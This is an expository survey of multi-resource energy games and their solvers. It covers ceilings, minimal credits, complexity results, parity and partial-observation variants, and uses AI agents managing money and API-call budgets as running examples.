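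The last of these is enough for four attempts of three calls each. If unused calls carried over, the agent would have all twelve calls after two waits, but it needs three waits because one call lapses each time. With a quota of six calls per minute, it could make two of these attempts each minute and would need to wait only once. An owner may therefore be able to choose between buying more time and a higher rate limit.

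Lemke and Bisping's method can include that choice by treating the ceiling as one more resource, which limits another without being used up, as the cups limit the shots. The solver can then list the sufficient ceilings along with the sufficient budgets.

Weak ceilings also change which loops are worth repeating. Hélouët and colleagues give an example with one resource, a ceiling of five and a target that the agent can reach once it has five units. One loop has the weights +2, −2 and +1, and seems to gain a unit each time. But an agent that enters it with four units rises only to five because of the ceiling, then drops to three and returns to four, so it never finishes the loop with more than four. Starting from zero, it has to take this loop three times and then switch to another with the weights +2, −5 and +5, which brings it to five. An agent that only has to keep running forever could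 stay on the first loop.

The table shows how hard it is to decide whether the agent can win when both the starting credit and the ceilings are fixed. The results for one resource come from Hélouët and colleagues' summary. For any number of resources, the first entry is from Jurdziński and colleagues and the other two are from Fahrenberg and colleagues.

| Upper bound | One resource, last forever | One resource, reach a target | Any number of resources, last forever |
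|---|---|---|---|
| None | in NP and coNP | in NP and coNP | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Weak | in NP and coNP | in coNP | EXPTIME-complete |
| Strict | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

A strict ceiling makes the problem harder for one resource, because the agent has to stay between two limits. *Bounding Average-energy Games*, by Bouyer, Hofman and colleagues, lists an effect on memory as well. The agent may need exponential memory with the ceiling, but needs none without it. When there are many resources, ceilings make the problem easier, because they stop the levels from growing without limit. With N positions, d resources and a ceiling of B on each resource, there are only N × (B + 1)^d combinations of position and levels, so an algorithm can go through them all.

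The last row has the same entry throughout because, as Fahrenberg and colleagues show, any number of strictly bounded resources can be translated into one. They write the resource levels side by side as blocks of digits in one very long number, with separators between the blocks. After any move, the environment may challenge the agent to prove that no block has overflowed.

Hélouët and colleagues also study *soft* ceilings, which the agent may exceed a limited number of times or by a limited total amount. With an opponent and one resource, the problem is still EXPTIME-complete under these ceilings.

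An owner who is still choosing a rate limit or a disk size needs to know which ceilings would work. As long as the moves don't depend on the ceiling, raising it never hurts, so the workable ceilings have a finite list of minimal values, just as credits do. *Quantities in Games and Modal Transition Systems* (Juhl, 2013) presents a method, from work with Kim Larsen and Jean-François Raskin, for constructing the exact set of ceilings that let the agent go on forever, under both strict and weak bounds.

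The method doesn't extend to moves whose weights contain the unknown ceiling, such as "charge by one full battery", because a bigger battery then also means a bigger charge and may no longer be an improvement. Fahrenberg and colleagues prove that with such moves it is undecidable whether some ceiling works, even without an opponent. This holds for two resources with strict bounds and for four with weak ones. Their proof turns the steps of an arbitrary computer program into moves of the agent, so that the agent can go on forever only if the program halts. An owner can avoid the problem by choosing a few candidate ceilings and solving the game for each, since the game is decidable once the ceiling is fixed.

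## How a solver finds a strategy and the least starting budgets

The game is easier to solve if the agent only has to survive a set number of rounds, where a round is one decision by the agent and any response from the environment. A solver can start with one round and work upward. The basic algorithm has three steps.

1. Let U₀ contain every position paired with every non-negative level.
2. Given Uₙ, let Uₙ₊₁ contain the pairs from which the agent has a move that leads into Uₙ whatever the environment does in response.
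3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.

After n rounds, Uₙ contains exactly the pairs from which the agent can survive n rounds. If the next round removes nothing, the agent can always stay in the set, so it can go on forever. No round removes a pair from which the agent can win, so the remaining pairs form the winning set.

Each of these sets is infinite, but like the winning set, it has finitely many minimal elements, which determine all the others. A solver can therefore store and calculate with just the list of minimal elements. To have at least e after a move of weight w, the agent must have at least max(0, e − w) in every entry before the move. If the environment chooses the move, the solver calculates this requirement for each possible move and takes the largest number in each entry, because the agent must be ready for all of them.

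The lists are much shorter than the sets. With four resources and levels from 0 to 4, there are 625 combinations of levels, but a list never needs more than 85 entries for one position. The 85 combinations whose levels add up to 8 can all be on one list, because none is at least as large as another in every resource. The maximum of 35 given by Chatterjee, Randour and Raskin is therefore too low. With three resources counted up to 1,000, there are about a billion combinations, and a list needs at most about 750,000 entries. If the owner uses units ten times as large and counts only up to 100, the maximum drops below 8,000.

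### A run that stops and a run that doesn't

In the example with price surges, the agent can win if a surge purchase has weight (−2, +3) but not if it has weight (−2, +1). In both versions, a sale has weight (+1, −1) and a normal purchase has weight (−1, +2). The table gives the minimal levels, written as (money, calls), at the position where the agent chooses.

| After round | Surge price (−2, +3) | Surge price (−2, +1) |
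|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1), (2, 0) | (0, 1), (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 2), (1, 1), (2, 0) | (0, 2), (1, 1), (2, 0) |
| 3 | no change | (0, 2), (1, 1), (3, 0) |
| 4 | | (0, 2), (2, 1), (3, 0) |
| 5 | | (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1), (4, 0) |

To survive one round, the agent needs either one call to sell, (0, 1), or two units of money to buy one, (2, 0), since the price may surge. To survive two rounds, it must end the first with at least one of these budgets. For a sale, the solver subtracts the weight (+1, −1) from each, getting (−1, 2) and (1, 1), then replaces the negative entry with zero to get (0, 2) and (1, 1). A purchase that must end with at least (0, 1) requires (1, 0) at the normal price and (2, 0) in a surge, so the agent needs (2, 0) to cover both cases. In the winnable version, the third round gives the same list, and the algorithm stops with the minimal credits found earlier.

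In the other version, the list never stops changing. Under the earlier scoring, where a unit of money is worth 2 points and a call is worth 3, every sale and every surge purchase lowers the agent's score by one point. Unless it starts with nothing, the agent gets stuck only at (1, 0), which is worth 2 points. The credits that remain after n rounds are therefore exactly those worth at least n + 2 points. For example, a credit of (10, 10) is worth 50 points and drops out in round 49. Every credit drops out eventually, but infinitely many remain after any given round.

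A long run doesn't prove that a game is lost, because some winnable games also take many rounds to settle. If the surge price is (−1000, +1001), the agent can win with a total of 1,000, but the algorithm removes levels in each of the first 1,000 rounds before it stops.

Games about reaching a target don't have this problem. Lemke and Bisping's algorithm starts with empty sets and adds winning budgets. Dickson's lemma rules out an endless sequence of such additions, but not of removals. Lemke and Bisping also used Isabelle, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, to check their proof that the algorithm is correct.

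### Adding a ceiling

Chatterjee, Randour and Raskin ensure the algorithm stops by choosing a ceiling C and counting any higher level as C, as under a weak upper bound. That leaves finitely many pairs, so the sets can't shrink forever. Any credit that remains at the end is also enough to win the original game, because having more than the solver counted can't hurt the agent.

The losing version of the example runs out of levels in round 47 with a ceiling of 10 and in round 97 with a ceiling of 20. The winnable version also runs out of levels if the ceiling is 1, because the agent can never hold the two units of money that a surge purchase costs. A ceiling of 2 gives the correct list.

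An empty set may therefore mean only that the ceiling is too low. A low ceiling can also eliminate a winning credit that lies below it. With the surge price of (−1000, +1001), a credit of (500, 500) wins, but the solver discards it under a ceiling of 999 because the agent can't save up the 1,000 units it needs. This example contradicts Chatterjee, Randour and Raskin's remark that their algorithm finds all the winning credits below whatever ceiling it uses.

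### Self-covering trees

To choose a ceiling that is certain to be high enough, a solver needs a bound on how far the levels can move under some winning strategy. *Reachability Games on Extended Vector Addition Systems with States* (Brázdil, Jančar and Kučera, 2010) studied this with *self-covering trees*. These are finite trees of instructions, like the one used to show why finite memory is enough for the agent, and they record the net change in every resource at each point. A branch ends when play returns to a position with at least as much of every resource as on an earlier visit.

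In the winnable version of the example, the agent can begin by buying. At the normal price, the net change in money and calls is (−1, +2), and one sale brings it to (0, +1). In a surge, it is (−2, +3), and two sales bring it to (0, +1). Both branches end there because the agent is back where it started, with as much money and one more call. The lowest net change on the tree is −2 for money and 0 for calls, so a starting budget of (2, 0) is enough to follow this strategy.

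The tree also gives a ceiling for each resource. If the tree is l moves deep and no weight entry is larger than W in size, every net change lies between −lW and +lW, so an agent that starts with lW of each resource stays between 0 and 2lW. The tree in the example is four moves deep, because asking for a price and receiving it are separate moves. Its largest weight entry is 3, so a ceiling of 24 is certain to work.

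A solver doesn't have the tree in advance, so it needs a bound on the depth. If no move changes a resource by more than one unit, Brázdil and colleagues prove that a winning agent always has a tree of depth at most

2^((b − 1)·N) · N^(c·d²),

where N is the number of positions, b is the largest number of moves leaving any of them and c is a fixed constant. Chatterjee, Randour and Raskin allow larger weights by replacing the second factor with (W·N + 1)^(c·d²).

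The power of two comes from combining trees. Suppose the environment has several responses at some position, and the agent has one tree for when the environment uses only the first response and another for when it uses only the rest. The agent can combine these into a tree for all the responses, with a depth of at most the sum of the two trees' depths. Each additional response can therefore double the depth. On a graph with 10,000 positions and two moves from each, the power of two alone is more than 10^3000.

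### Bounding games

Jurdziński and colleagues avoid this exponential growth by studying a different game. In a *bounding game*, the agent must keep every level within some finite distance of its starting point, so it loses if any surplus or debt grows without limit. Since a surplus does no harm in an energy game, they add moves that let the agent discard one unit of any resource. With these moves, the agent can win the bounding game exactly when it can win the energy game from some starting credit. Without them, it would lose the bounding game even in the winnable version of the example, because every purchase there raises the total of money and calls and nothing lowers it.

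The next step replaces the bounding game with a *first-cycle game*, which ends as soon as play returns to a position it has already visited. Before each of the agent's moves, the environment announces a perfect half-space, which amounts to a set of point values for the resources, with rules for breaking ties. The environment wins if the cycle loses points under the part of the scoring shared by all the announcements made during the cycle. The game can't last more moves than there are positions, so one of the players must have a winning strategy.

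In the winnable version of the example, the agent can gain points whatever point values the environment chooses. If a unit of money is worth more than a call, a sale gains points. Otherwise, a purchase gains points at either price. If a resource has a negative value, the agent gains points by throwing a unit away. In the losing version, the environment announces 2 points for money and 3 for calls and always charges the surge price, so every cycle loses points.

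A winning strategy for the short game can be turned into one for the endless game. The environment repeats its short-game strategy, forgetting each cycle once it is complete, and the levels drift without limit.

The agent's strategy is more complicated, because it has to prevent drift in every direction. It counts how often each cycle weight has occurred. When some counts become too high, it looks for a half-space that contains all the overused weights and plays the short strategy that avoids cycles in that half-space. If there is no such half-space, some whole-number mix of the overused weights adds up to zero. The agent can then subtract that mix from its counts, because those cycles have cancelled each other out. Jurdziński and colleagues prove that the counts stay below a fixed limit, which also limits the levels. A winning agent can keep every level in the bounding game within

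(4 · |V| · ‖E‖)^(2(d + 2)³)

of its starting point, where |V| is the number of positions and ‖E‖ is the largest entry in any weight. The number of positions is no longer in the exponent. For a graph with 10,000 positions, two resources and a largest weight of 3, the limit is about 10^650.

Colcombet and colleagues later found a faster way to solve bounding games. *Games with Discrete Resources* (Schmitz, Colcombet and colleagues, 2017) outlines the chain of translations behind it, which ends in a mean-payoff game with a single number on each move. Each position in the translated game also records the half-space that the environment has announced. The translation combines the scores and their tie-breaks into one large number, with the most important score in the leading digits. For d resources, the exponent in the running-time bound then grows like d³ instead of d⁴. With three resources, that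 is 27 instead of 81, ignoring constant factors that neither bound specifies.

### What the bound is good for

The surge example has two positions, two resources and a largest weight of 3, so the formula gives a ceiling of 24^128, or about 10^177. The tree gave a ceiling of 24, and the algorithm needed only 2. A ceiling of 2 allows nine possible levels at each position, compared with more than 10^353 under the formula's ceiling.

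No computer could work through that many levels, so the bound is useful mainly as a proof that the algorithm eventually stops. It is a poor guide to the running time on a particular game, which depends heavily on the lowest ceiling that works. Chatterjee, Randour and Raskin therefore suggest starting with a small ceiling and raising it only if no winning credit remains.

This search ends early only if the agent can win. If the agent loses from every credit, the solver would have to raise the ceiling all the way to the theoretical bound. But in that case the environment has a memoryless strategy that beats the agent from every credit, and Brázdil and colleagues point out that a program can try all such strategies one by one. A solver could alternate between trying a higher ceiling for the agent and trying another memoryless strategy for the environment, and one of the two searches must eventually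 succeed.

The second search can be slow on larger graphs. The environment has only two memoryless strategies to try in the losing version of the example, but it would have more than a billion if it had two choices at each of 30 positions.

### From the winning set to a controller

When the algorithm stops with a winning credit, the owner also has a strategy. Brázdil and colleagues store one move for each minimal winning level at the agent's positions. At any other winning level, the agent finds a minimal level that it can cover and makes the move stored there, which still works with the extra resources.

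Chatterjee, Randour and Raskin build a controller that doesn't need to read the balances. It stores one of the minimal levels as a cautious estimate of the agent's balances and updates this estimate after every round. For the winnable version of the example, the controller needs three such estimates.

| Estimate | Action | Level after the action | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | sell | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
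| (1, 1) | sell | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (2, 0) | buy at the normal price | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| (2, 0) | buy at the surge price | (0, 3) | (0, 2) |

After a purchase at either price, the controller leaves one call out of its estimate. Because the controller only rounds down, the agent always has at least as much as the estimate, and so has enough for every action in the table. But the controller never uses the surplus that builds up. An agent that can read its balances could use some of that surplus, as long as it stays in the winning set.

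This construction also limits the controller's size to at most one memory state for each minimal level at the agent's positions. A self-covering tree can serve as a controller too, but it branches every time the environment has a choice, so it can be far larger. Chatterjee, Randour and Raskin shrink the tree by merging points that have the same depth, position and net change, because the agent can continue in the same way from each. This reduces the worst-case size from doubly exponential to exponential.

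### Finding every minimal credit

A ceiling high enough to find one winning credit can still be too low to find others. Suppose an agent can shut down safely by spending either one unit of money or 1,000 calls. The minimal credits are (1, 0) and (0, 1000), but with any ceiling below 1,000 the algorithm finds only the first. An owner with no money but plenty of unused calls would need the second.

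Brázdil and colleagues find the complete list of least starting budgets by limiting more resources at each stage. They first treat every resource as unlimited and find the positions from which the agent can win. Then they limit one resource and find the least amount of it that is enough while the others remain unlimited. They repeat this for each resource, then limit two at once, and so on. Each stage bounds the numbers they have to check in the next.

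In the winnable version of the example, the agent needs no money if its calls are unlimited and no calls if its money is unlimited. When both resources are limited, the least starting budgets are (0, 2), (2, 0) and (1, 1). A solver can't find (1, 1) just by replacing "unlimited" with a number in the earlier answers. Jurdziński and colleagues show that a solver can compute the full list of least budgets in pseudo-polynomial time if the number of resources is fixed.

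*Solving Parity Games on Integer Vectors* obtains the list of minimal credits from yes-or-no answers, using a general method by Rüdiger Valk and Matthias Jantzen. The solver fixes the levels of some resources and decides whether any amounts of the others would let the agent win. For example, it might determine whether an agent with one unit of money could win with some number of calls. A solver that can answer every question of this kind can compute all the minimal credits. The method also works when the agent must repeat a task forever while protecting its budgets.

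Brázdil and colleagues also allow moves that add as much of a resource as the agent chooses. Their example is a workshop that makes puppets and can order any number of screws. The manager can use the minimal credits to work out how large an order must be to stay in the winning set. No order ever needs to exceed a computable limit, although the model allows orders of any size.

### Solvers in practice

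The number of positions can grow quickly when each one records several facts. In *Symbolic BDD and ADD Algorithms for Energy Games*, Maoz, Pistiner and Ringert (2016) use an elevator controller as an example. Each position records the floor where the elevator received the request, the destination, the current floor, whether a request is pending and the latest command. There are 750 reachable positions with five floors, 6,000 with ten and 750,000 with fifty.

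Their solvers avoid listing these positions one by one by using *decision diagrams*, which are compact graphs that represent functions of yes-or-no variables. One solver keeps a separate diagram for each energy level, showing the positions where that level is the least credit needed. The other stores the least credit for every position in a single diagram with numbers at its endpoints. *Energy mu-Calculus* (2020) reports that the single diagram scaled better in its evaluation. The paper also extends this approach to more complex goals, such as serving requests again and again without running out of energy.

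Both projects handle only one resource. Their diagrams can store one number per position, but a game with several resources may need a list of minimal credits for each position.

Acacia+, a tool that generates controllers from logical specifications, handles several resources. Its users can combine rules about what the controller must do with targets for several long-run averages, such as how often a server grants access that nobody requested. The tool translates the specification into an energy game and solves it using lists of minimal levels and a ceiling that it raises gradually. Chatterjee, Randour and Raskin report that in practical benchmarks it usually found winning strategies at fairly low ceilings, often far below the theoretical bound.

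Lemke and Bisping's two prototypes also handle several resources, in games where an agent has to finish a task. Researchers are still finding uses for solvers of endless games. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026), for example, translates questions about which long-run averages a player can guarantee with finite memory into energy games with several resources.

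## How hard the question is, and where no algorithm exists

Most owners already have a budget and want to know whether it is enough, which is the given-credit problem. With several resources, this is much harder than the unknown-credit problem, which asks whether some budget, however large, would be enough.

| Number of resources | Is some credit enough? | Is this credit enough? |
|---|---|---|
| One | in P | in P |
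| Fixed, two or more | pseudo-polynomial | pseudo-polynomial and EXPTIME-complete |
| Unlimited | coNP-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

The entries for one resource date from November 2026. In the last row, the number of resources may grow with the graph. Velner and colleagues give the proof for that row's first entry, and Jurdziński and colleagues completed the proof for its second.

The two labels in the middle row are compatible, because a pseudo-polynomial algorithm can still take time exponential in the number of digits. EXPTIME-completeness means that no algorithm can run in time polynomial in the number of digits on every input. Counting in thousands of tokens will therefore remain useful even if somebody finds a better algorithm.

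### When any budget will do

If no initial credit is enough, the environment has a memoryless winning strategy, which fixes one move at each of its positions. Given this strategy, a program can delete the environment's other moves and check in polynomial time that the agent can't reach a closed walk with no net loss of any resource. The unknown-credit problem is therefore in coNP.

Finding such a strategy can be hard. Velner and colleagues show this using 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The game for a list of clauses has two resources per variable, one for "true" and one for "false". In each round, the agent names a clause and the environment picks one of its alternatives. The resource for that alternative loses one unit, and the resource for its opposite gains one.

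For example, no choice of values satisfies all three of the clauses "A or B", "not A" and "not B". If the environment always answers the first clause with A, the agent can alternate between the first and second clauses, and the gains and losses cancel. If it always answers with B, the agent can alternate between the first and third. The environment gains nothing by mixing its answers when the starting credit is not fixed in advance, so some amount of starting credit is enough for the agent.

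Without the clause "not B", the environment can answer B to the first clause and "not A" to the second. These answers never contradict each other, so the resources for B and "not A" only fall, and any initial credit eventually runs out. In general, the environment wins exactly when some choice of values satisfies all the clauses.

All the weights in this construction are −1, 0 or 1, so an owner can't make these games easier by rounding. The difficulty comes from the number of resources.

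### Why a stated budget is harder

An agent that can choose its starting credit can take enough to cover any short-term losses, so those losses don't matter. When the starting credit is fixed in advance, the exact amounts do matter, and a game can be designed around them so that the agent has to solve an arithmetic problem.

In an invented example, an agent has 11 prepaid calls and gets a receipt for each call it uses. It must hand in 11 receipts to close the job, and then it can idle without using calls or receipts. It can use one or three calls at a time in workspace A, and two or three in workspace B. After each batch, the environment chooses the next workspace. With levels written as (calls, receipts), a batch of three has weight (−3, +3) and closing the job has weight (0, −11).

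The agent starts in A with (11, 0), so it has to use exactly 11 calls, which the environment can prevent. Whenever the agent has 2, 5, 8 or 11 calls left, the environment puts it in A, where it can't use two calls at once. Whenever it has 1, 4, 7 or 10 left, the environment puts it in B, where it can't use just one. No batch brings the number of calls left to a multiple of three, so the agent never reaches zero. With 10 calls and a charge of 10 receipts, the agent would win by using one call and then three at a time.

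One spare call or receipt is also enough to close the job. From (12, 0), the agent can use all its calls in threes and close the job with one receipt left over. From (11, 1), three batches of three take it to (2, 10), where it can get enough receipts by using one call in A or two in B. If the agent can choose any initial credit, it can start with (0, 11) and close the job immediately.

Games in which players count down to exactly zero in this way are called *countdown games*. Marcin Jurdziński, François Laroussinie and Jeremy Sproston proved that deciding who wins them is EXPTIME-complete when the numbers are written in digits. The translation above works for any countdown game, so the given-credit problem is EXPTIME-hard with only two resources, although the result is often quoted for four or more.

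For a fixed number of resources, Jurdziński and colleagues solve the given-credit problem in time

(|V| · ‖E‖ · (‖b‖ + 1))^(2^(O(d · log d))),

where |V| is the number of positions, ‖E‖ the largest entry in any weight and ‖b‖ the largest entry in the stated credit. Their bound for the unknown-credit problem is (|V| · ‖E‖)^(O(d⁴)). The exponent is so much larger for a stated credit because the proof limits one more resource at each stage, and each stage raises the previous bound to a power. If we ignore the unspecified constants, 2^(d · log d) equals d^d, which is 3,125 for five resources and ten billion for ten. The corresponding values of d⁴ are 625 and 10,000.

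The problem is much easier when there are two resources and no move changes either by more than one unit. Jakub Chaloupka showed that this case is P-complete, so it has a polynomial-time algorithm.

### Counting to enormous numbers

When the number of resources is unlimited, a game can simulate much larger computations. Jean-Baptiste Courtois and Sylvain Schmitz proved in *Alternating Vector Addition Systems with States* (2014) that this makes the given-credit problem 2EXPTIME-hard. They built on a method Richard Lipton devised in 1976.

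The method stores a number x as two resources with levels x and B − x, where B is a fixed total. To prove that x is zero, the agent uses B units of the second resource and then gets them back. It has enough units to do this only if x is zero. The receipts in the earlier example work the same way.

A single move can't subtract a number with exponentially many digits, because the weight would be too long to write down. Lipton's method uses nested loops instead. Once the game can count reliably to B, it can run one loop of B rounds inside another and subtract one unit each time, which removes B² units. This gives a reliable test for numbers up to B², and the game can use that test to build the next level. Starting from 2, the totals are 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. Twenty levels reach a number with more than 315,000 digits, and each level adds only a few resources.

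A number that large can store exponentially many bits, so the game can simulate two players who take turns controlling a computer with exponential memory. The problems that such contests can decide are exactly those in 2EXPTIME.

The construction fails if the agent may choose its initial credit, because it could start with B extra units of every complementary resource and pass each test even when its claims are false.

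### One resource after the discoveries of 2026

Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the results in theoretical computer science, lists a group of papers with quasi-polynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. The papers cover mean-payoff games with and without chance moves, and games that combine an average-payoff goal with a task that must be done repeatedly.

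Soleymani and Farina (2026) independently reached quasi-polynomial time in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. Their method starts from an older idea for *discounted* games, where later gains count slightly less than earlier ones. Each position starts with a provisional value. An update revises that value by looking one move ahead and taking the best option at the agent's positions and the worst at the environment's. Only the true values stay the same after an update.

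Each update brings the provisional values closer to the true ones, so repeating it eventually works. But if the discount is very slight, as it must be to solve a game about averages, the values converge so slowly that exponentially many updates may be needed.

Soleymani and Farina instead keep a range for the value of each position. In each round they cut one eighth off every range, from the top or the bottom, without losing the true value. If all the ranges start with a width of one, 104 rounds bring them below a millionth. The hard part is deciding which end to cut. The algorithm splits the positions into two halves, solves the smaller problem for each half and combines the answers into a rough guide. This guide is reliable only when a true value lies extremely close to an end of its range. The algorithm therefore takes a majority vote over many such guides, which is reliable when the true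 value lies anywhere in the eighth that might be cut.

For a game with N positions, the running-time bound has an exponent of C · log² N, where C is an unspecified constant. With 1,000 positions, log² N is about 100 in base 2, so the older pseudo-polynomial algorithms remain the better choice for moderate weights.

Soleymani and Farina's method works for any update that never moves two sets of values further apart. They say OpenAI's algorithms also use the fact that, in games, raising the value of one position never lowers the updated value of another.

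The polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games that Kalai reported in late November improves on both. It puts the unknown-credit problem for one resource in P, by way of mean-payoff games.

Soleymani and Farina list one-resource energy games among the problems equivalent to mean-payoff games. Letting the environment send play back to the start after any move, with a weight of +b, turns an energy game with a given starting credit b into a mean-payoff game.

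If b is enough, the agent can restart its winning strategy after each reset. Its gains and losses between two resets, plus the b units from the second, add up to at least zero, so its long-run average can't be negative. If b isn't enough, the environment can force an overdraft within a fixed number of moves and then reset. Each such cycle loses at least one unit and has bounded length, so the average is negative.

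In the earlier example with a small and a large model, the agent needs a credit of 3. With b = 2, it can call the large model for three units, but the environment resets immediately and returns only two. If the agent calls the small model instead, two customers refuse to pay, and the environment resets when the next call overdraws the budget. The agent loses a unit either way. With b = 3, it can call the large model every time and break even on an immediate reset.

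A mean-payoff algorithm therefore solves both credit problems for one resource, and the polynomial algorithm puts both in P. A solver can also use it to find the least sufficient credit by binary search. With 1,000 positions and losses of at most a million per move, the least sufficient credit, if there is one, is below a billion, so the search has to check only about 30 credits.

The owner also needs the agent's moves, which are not easy to find from the long-run averages alone. Dorfman and Zwick prove that finding optimal strategies from the values of all positions is as hard as solving a mean-payoff game from scratch, up to polynomial factors. This holds even if one player's optimal strategy is known and only the other's must be found. Least credits are more useful because at each position, the agent can pick any move after which its credit still covers the least credit of the next position.

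The reset doesn't work with several resources. For example, the agent that sells reports with weight (+1, −1) and buys calls with weight (−1, +2) loses from (0, 0), because either move overdraws a resource. In the version with resets, the environment can reset after every move, and each of those moves would have been an overdraft in the original game. But the agent can alternate between selling and buying, so that its gains in each round cover its losses in the next. It therefore wins the game with resets if it starts with some credit, even though it loses the original game from (0, 0).

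### What the new algorithms leave alone

The 2026 results don't make the given-credit problem easier when there are many resources. Courtois and Schmitz proved that it is 2EXPTIME-hard without relying on any unproved assumption. The *time hierarchy theorem* shows that some questions need more time than others. Its proof uses a program that reads another program, runs it for that program's full time allotment and then gives the opposite answer. No program with the smaller allotment can give the same answers, because when given its own code it would have to give the opposite of its own answer. 2EXPTIME therefore contains questions outside EXPTIME, so a 2EXPTIME-complete question has no singly exponential algorithm, let alone a polynomial one.

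This theorem is about the worst case, so a particular agent's game may still be easy. But no algorithm can be fast on all games with many resources and a stated credit.

The evidence that the unknown-credit problem is hard is weaker. Until October 2026, researchers could cite the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3SAT needs exponential time. Since the game for n variables has 2n resources, the hypothesis implied that solving such games takes time exponential in the number of resources. The hypothesis turned out to be false, but the faster algorithm for 3SAT still isn't polynomial. Whether the unknown-credit problem has a polynomial algorithm depends on whether P = NP.

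Whether P = NP was still unsolved in November, according to *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow, 2026), and Fortnow writes that none of the October results bring an answer closer. A proof that P = NP would give an efficient way to tell whether a sufficient budget exists, for any number of resources, but checking whether a particular budget is enough would remain as hard as before.

### Adding a duty to serve requests

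If idling uses no resources, an agent can win a plain energy game by ignoring its customers. *Energy parity games* rule this out by adding a second condition for winning.

Each position has a number called its *priority*. The agent wins if it never overdraws a resource and the highest priority that recurs forever is even. For a support agent, an idle position might have priority 0, a position with an unanswered request priority 1, and a position where the agent has just answered priority 2. If a request stays open forever, the highest recurring priority is 1 and the agent loses. If requests keep arriving and the agent answers each one, the highest recurring priority is 2. If requests stop arriving and none is left open, it is 0. Further priorities can express more complicated duties.

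The duty can change which budgets are enough. Suppose each answer uses one unit of money and the agent has no income. Customers can keep asking, so no amount of credit is enough, although the plain game needed none. The condition also sets no time limit. An agent can leave every request open for a million moves and still win, so an owner who wants a deadline still needs the extra resource described earlier, which each delivery refills.

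With several resources, the unknown-credit problem remains coNP-complete when parity is added. For a stated credit, *Solving Parity Games on Integer Vectors* proved in 2013 that the problem is decidable, so its method for listing the minimal credits works here too. The best known bound on the running time was then *non-elementary*, a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the input. Colcombet and colleagues lowered the bound to 2EXPTIME in their paper on perfect half-space games, which is the best possible because the problem is already 2EXPTIME-hard without parity. Their algorithm runs in pseudo-polynomial time if the numbers of resources and priorities are fixed.

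For one resource, *Energy Parity Games* showed that the unknown-credit problem is equivalent to deciding the winner of a mean-payoff game with a parity condition. OpenAI's October collection contains a quasi-polynomial algorithm for these mean-payoff games, so the unknown-credit problem can also be solved in quasi-polynomial time.

### Costs the agent can't see

The games so far assume that both players see every move. A deployed agent may not know which pricing tier a service has put it in or how much work a request has triggered elsewhere, and it may not be billed until later. In a game with *partial observation*, some positions look the same to the agent, so it has to make the same choice in all of them. It also can't see the weights, so it can't be sure of its energy level.

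This makes a single resource behave like several. Suppose a service is in one of two modes. Action a gains one unit in the first mode and loses one in the second, and action b does the reverse. An agent that could see the mode would always pick the action that gains a unit, but an agent that can't must keep both of its possible levels from falling below zero. This is the same as playing with two resources, where a has weight (+1, −1) and b has weight (−1, +1). The agent then needs a credit of 1 and has to alternate between the two actions.

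Degorre, Doyen and colleagues (2010) proved in *Energy and Mean-Payoff Games with Imperfect Information* that the given-credit problem is still decidable under partial observation. The solver keeps a list of the lowest possible energy level at each position where the agent might be. By Dickson's lemma, any endless play that the agent survives eventually reaches a list with the same positions as an earlier one and levels at least as high. From there the agent can repeat its earlier actions, so the solver needs to explore only a finite tree.

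That tree can be extremely large. When the environment secretly moves between positions, one entry in the list can replace another, so the levels can go through very long sequences before any repetition. Guillermo Pérez showed in 2017 that the given-credit problem is *Ackermann-complete*, even with one resource. The Ackermann function eventually outgrows every tower of exponentials of fixed height. A standard version begins 1, 3, 7, 61, and the next value is a tower of seven twos, minus three.

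Degorre and colleagues proved that the unknown-credit problem is undecidable even with a single resource. The problem is easier here when the credit is stated, which is the reverse of the usual order.

The proof uses *counter machines*, simple programs that can add one to a counter, subtract one from it and test whether it is zero. With two counters, such programs can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide in general whether a given program stops.

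In outline, the agent has to recite the program's steps from beginning to end, repeatedly, while the environment secretly chooses what to check. To expose a false claim that a counter is zero, the environment can take one unit from the agent for every addition to that counter since the start of the recital and return one for every subtraction. If the counter really is zero, the two cancel. Otherwise the agent has a net loss. Reversing the signs exposes a subtraction from a counter that was already zero. Because the agent can't see which check is running, it can't choose how to cheat so as to avoid that check, and an agent that cheats in every recital loses at least one unit each time.

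Another check subtracts one unit for every step until the recital ends. If the program stops after n steps, an agent that recites correctly can keep going forever with a credit of n. If the program never stops, the agent must either make an error or recite forever, and both exhaust any credit. An algorithm for the unknown-credit problem could therefore determine whether the program stops. The problem with a stated credit remains decidable because the credit limits how long the recital can be.

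The problem is much easier if the agent can see every weight as it occurs. Degorre and colleagues show that both credit problems are then EXPTIME-complete for one resource. The agent may still be unsure of its position, but it always knows its energy level. A solver can therefore treat each set of possible positions as a single position in an ordinary energy game. The number of such sets is finite, though it may be exponential.

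### Agents that call other agents

An ordinary energy game has a finite graph, so it can't model an agent with an unlimited number of unfinished tasks. But some agents hand part of a task to a sub-agent, which may call another, and each caller waits until the agent it called has finished. The usual model for this is a *stack*, a list that a program can change only by adding or removing an item at the top. A call adds the waiting task, and a return removes it.

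Abdulla, Atig and colleagues (2014) proved in *Infinite-State Energy Games* that with an unlimited stack, both credit problems are undecidable even for one resource. One way to see this is to have the agent simulate a counter machine and keep the full record of the computation on the stack. For each step, the agent adds an entry to the stack and gains one unit of its only resource. The environment can interrupt at any time to dispute the agent's latest claim.

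After an interruption, play goes back through the record, removing the entries one by one and taking back the unit the agent gained for each. If the agent has claimed that a counter is zero, removing an addition to that counter takes one further unit, and removing a subtraction returns one. When the stack is empty, the agent's level has changed by minus the true value of the counter. If the claim was true, the agent breaks even, and its level stays at or above zero throughout because the units it has yet to give back cover any temporary loss. If the counter was at 3, the agent ends up 3 units short. With the signs reversed, the same procedure detects a subtraction from zero.

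From a credit of zero, the agent can therefore survive exactly when the program runs forever. If the starting credit is left open, the agent could use extra credit to cover a few lies, so the game restarts after each dispute. If the program stops, the agent must then keep lying, and it loses at least one unit each time until any credit runs out.

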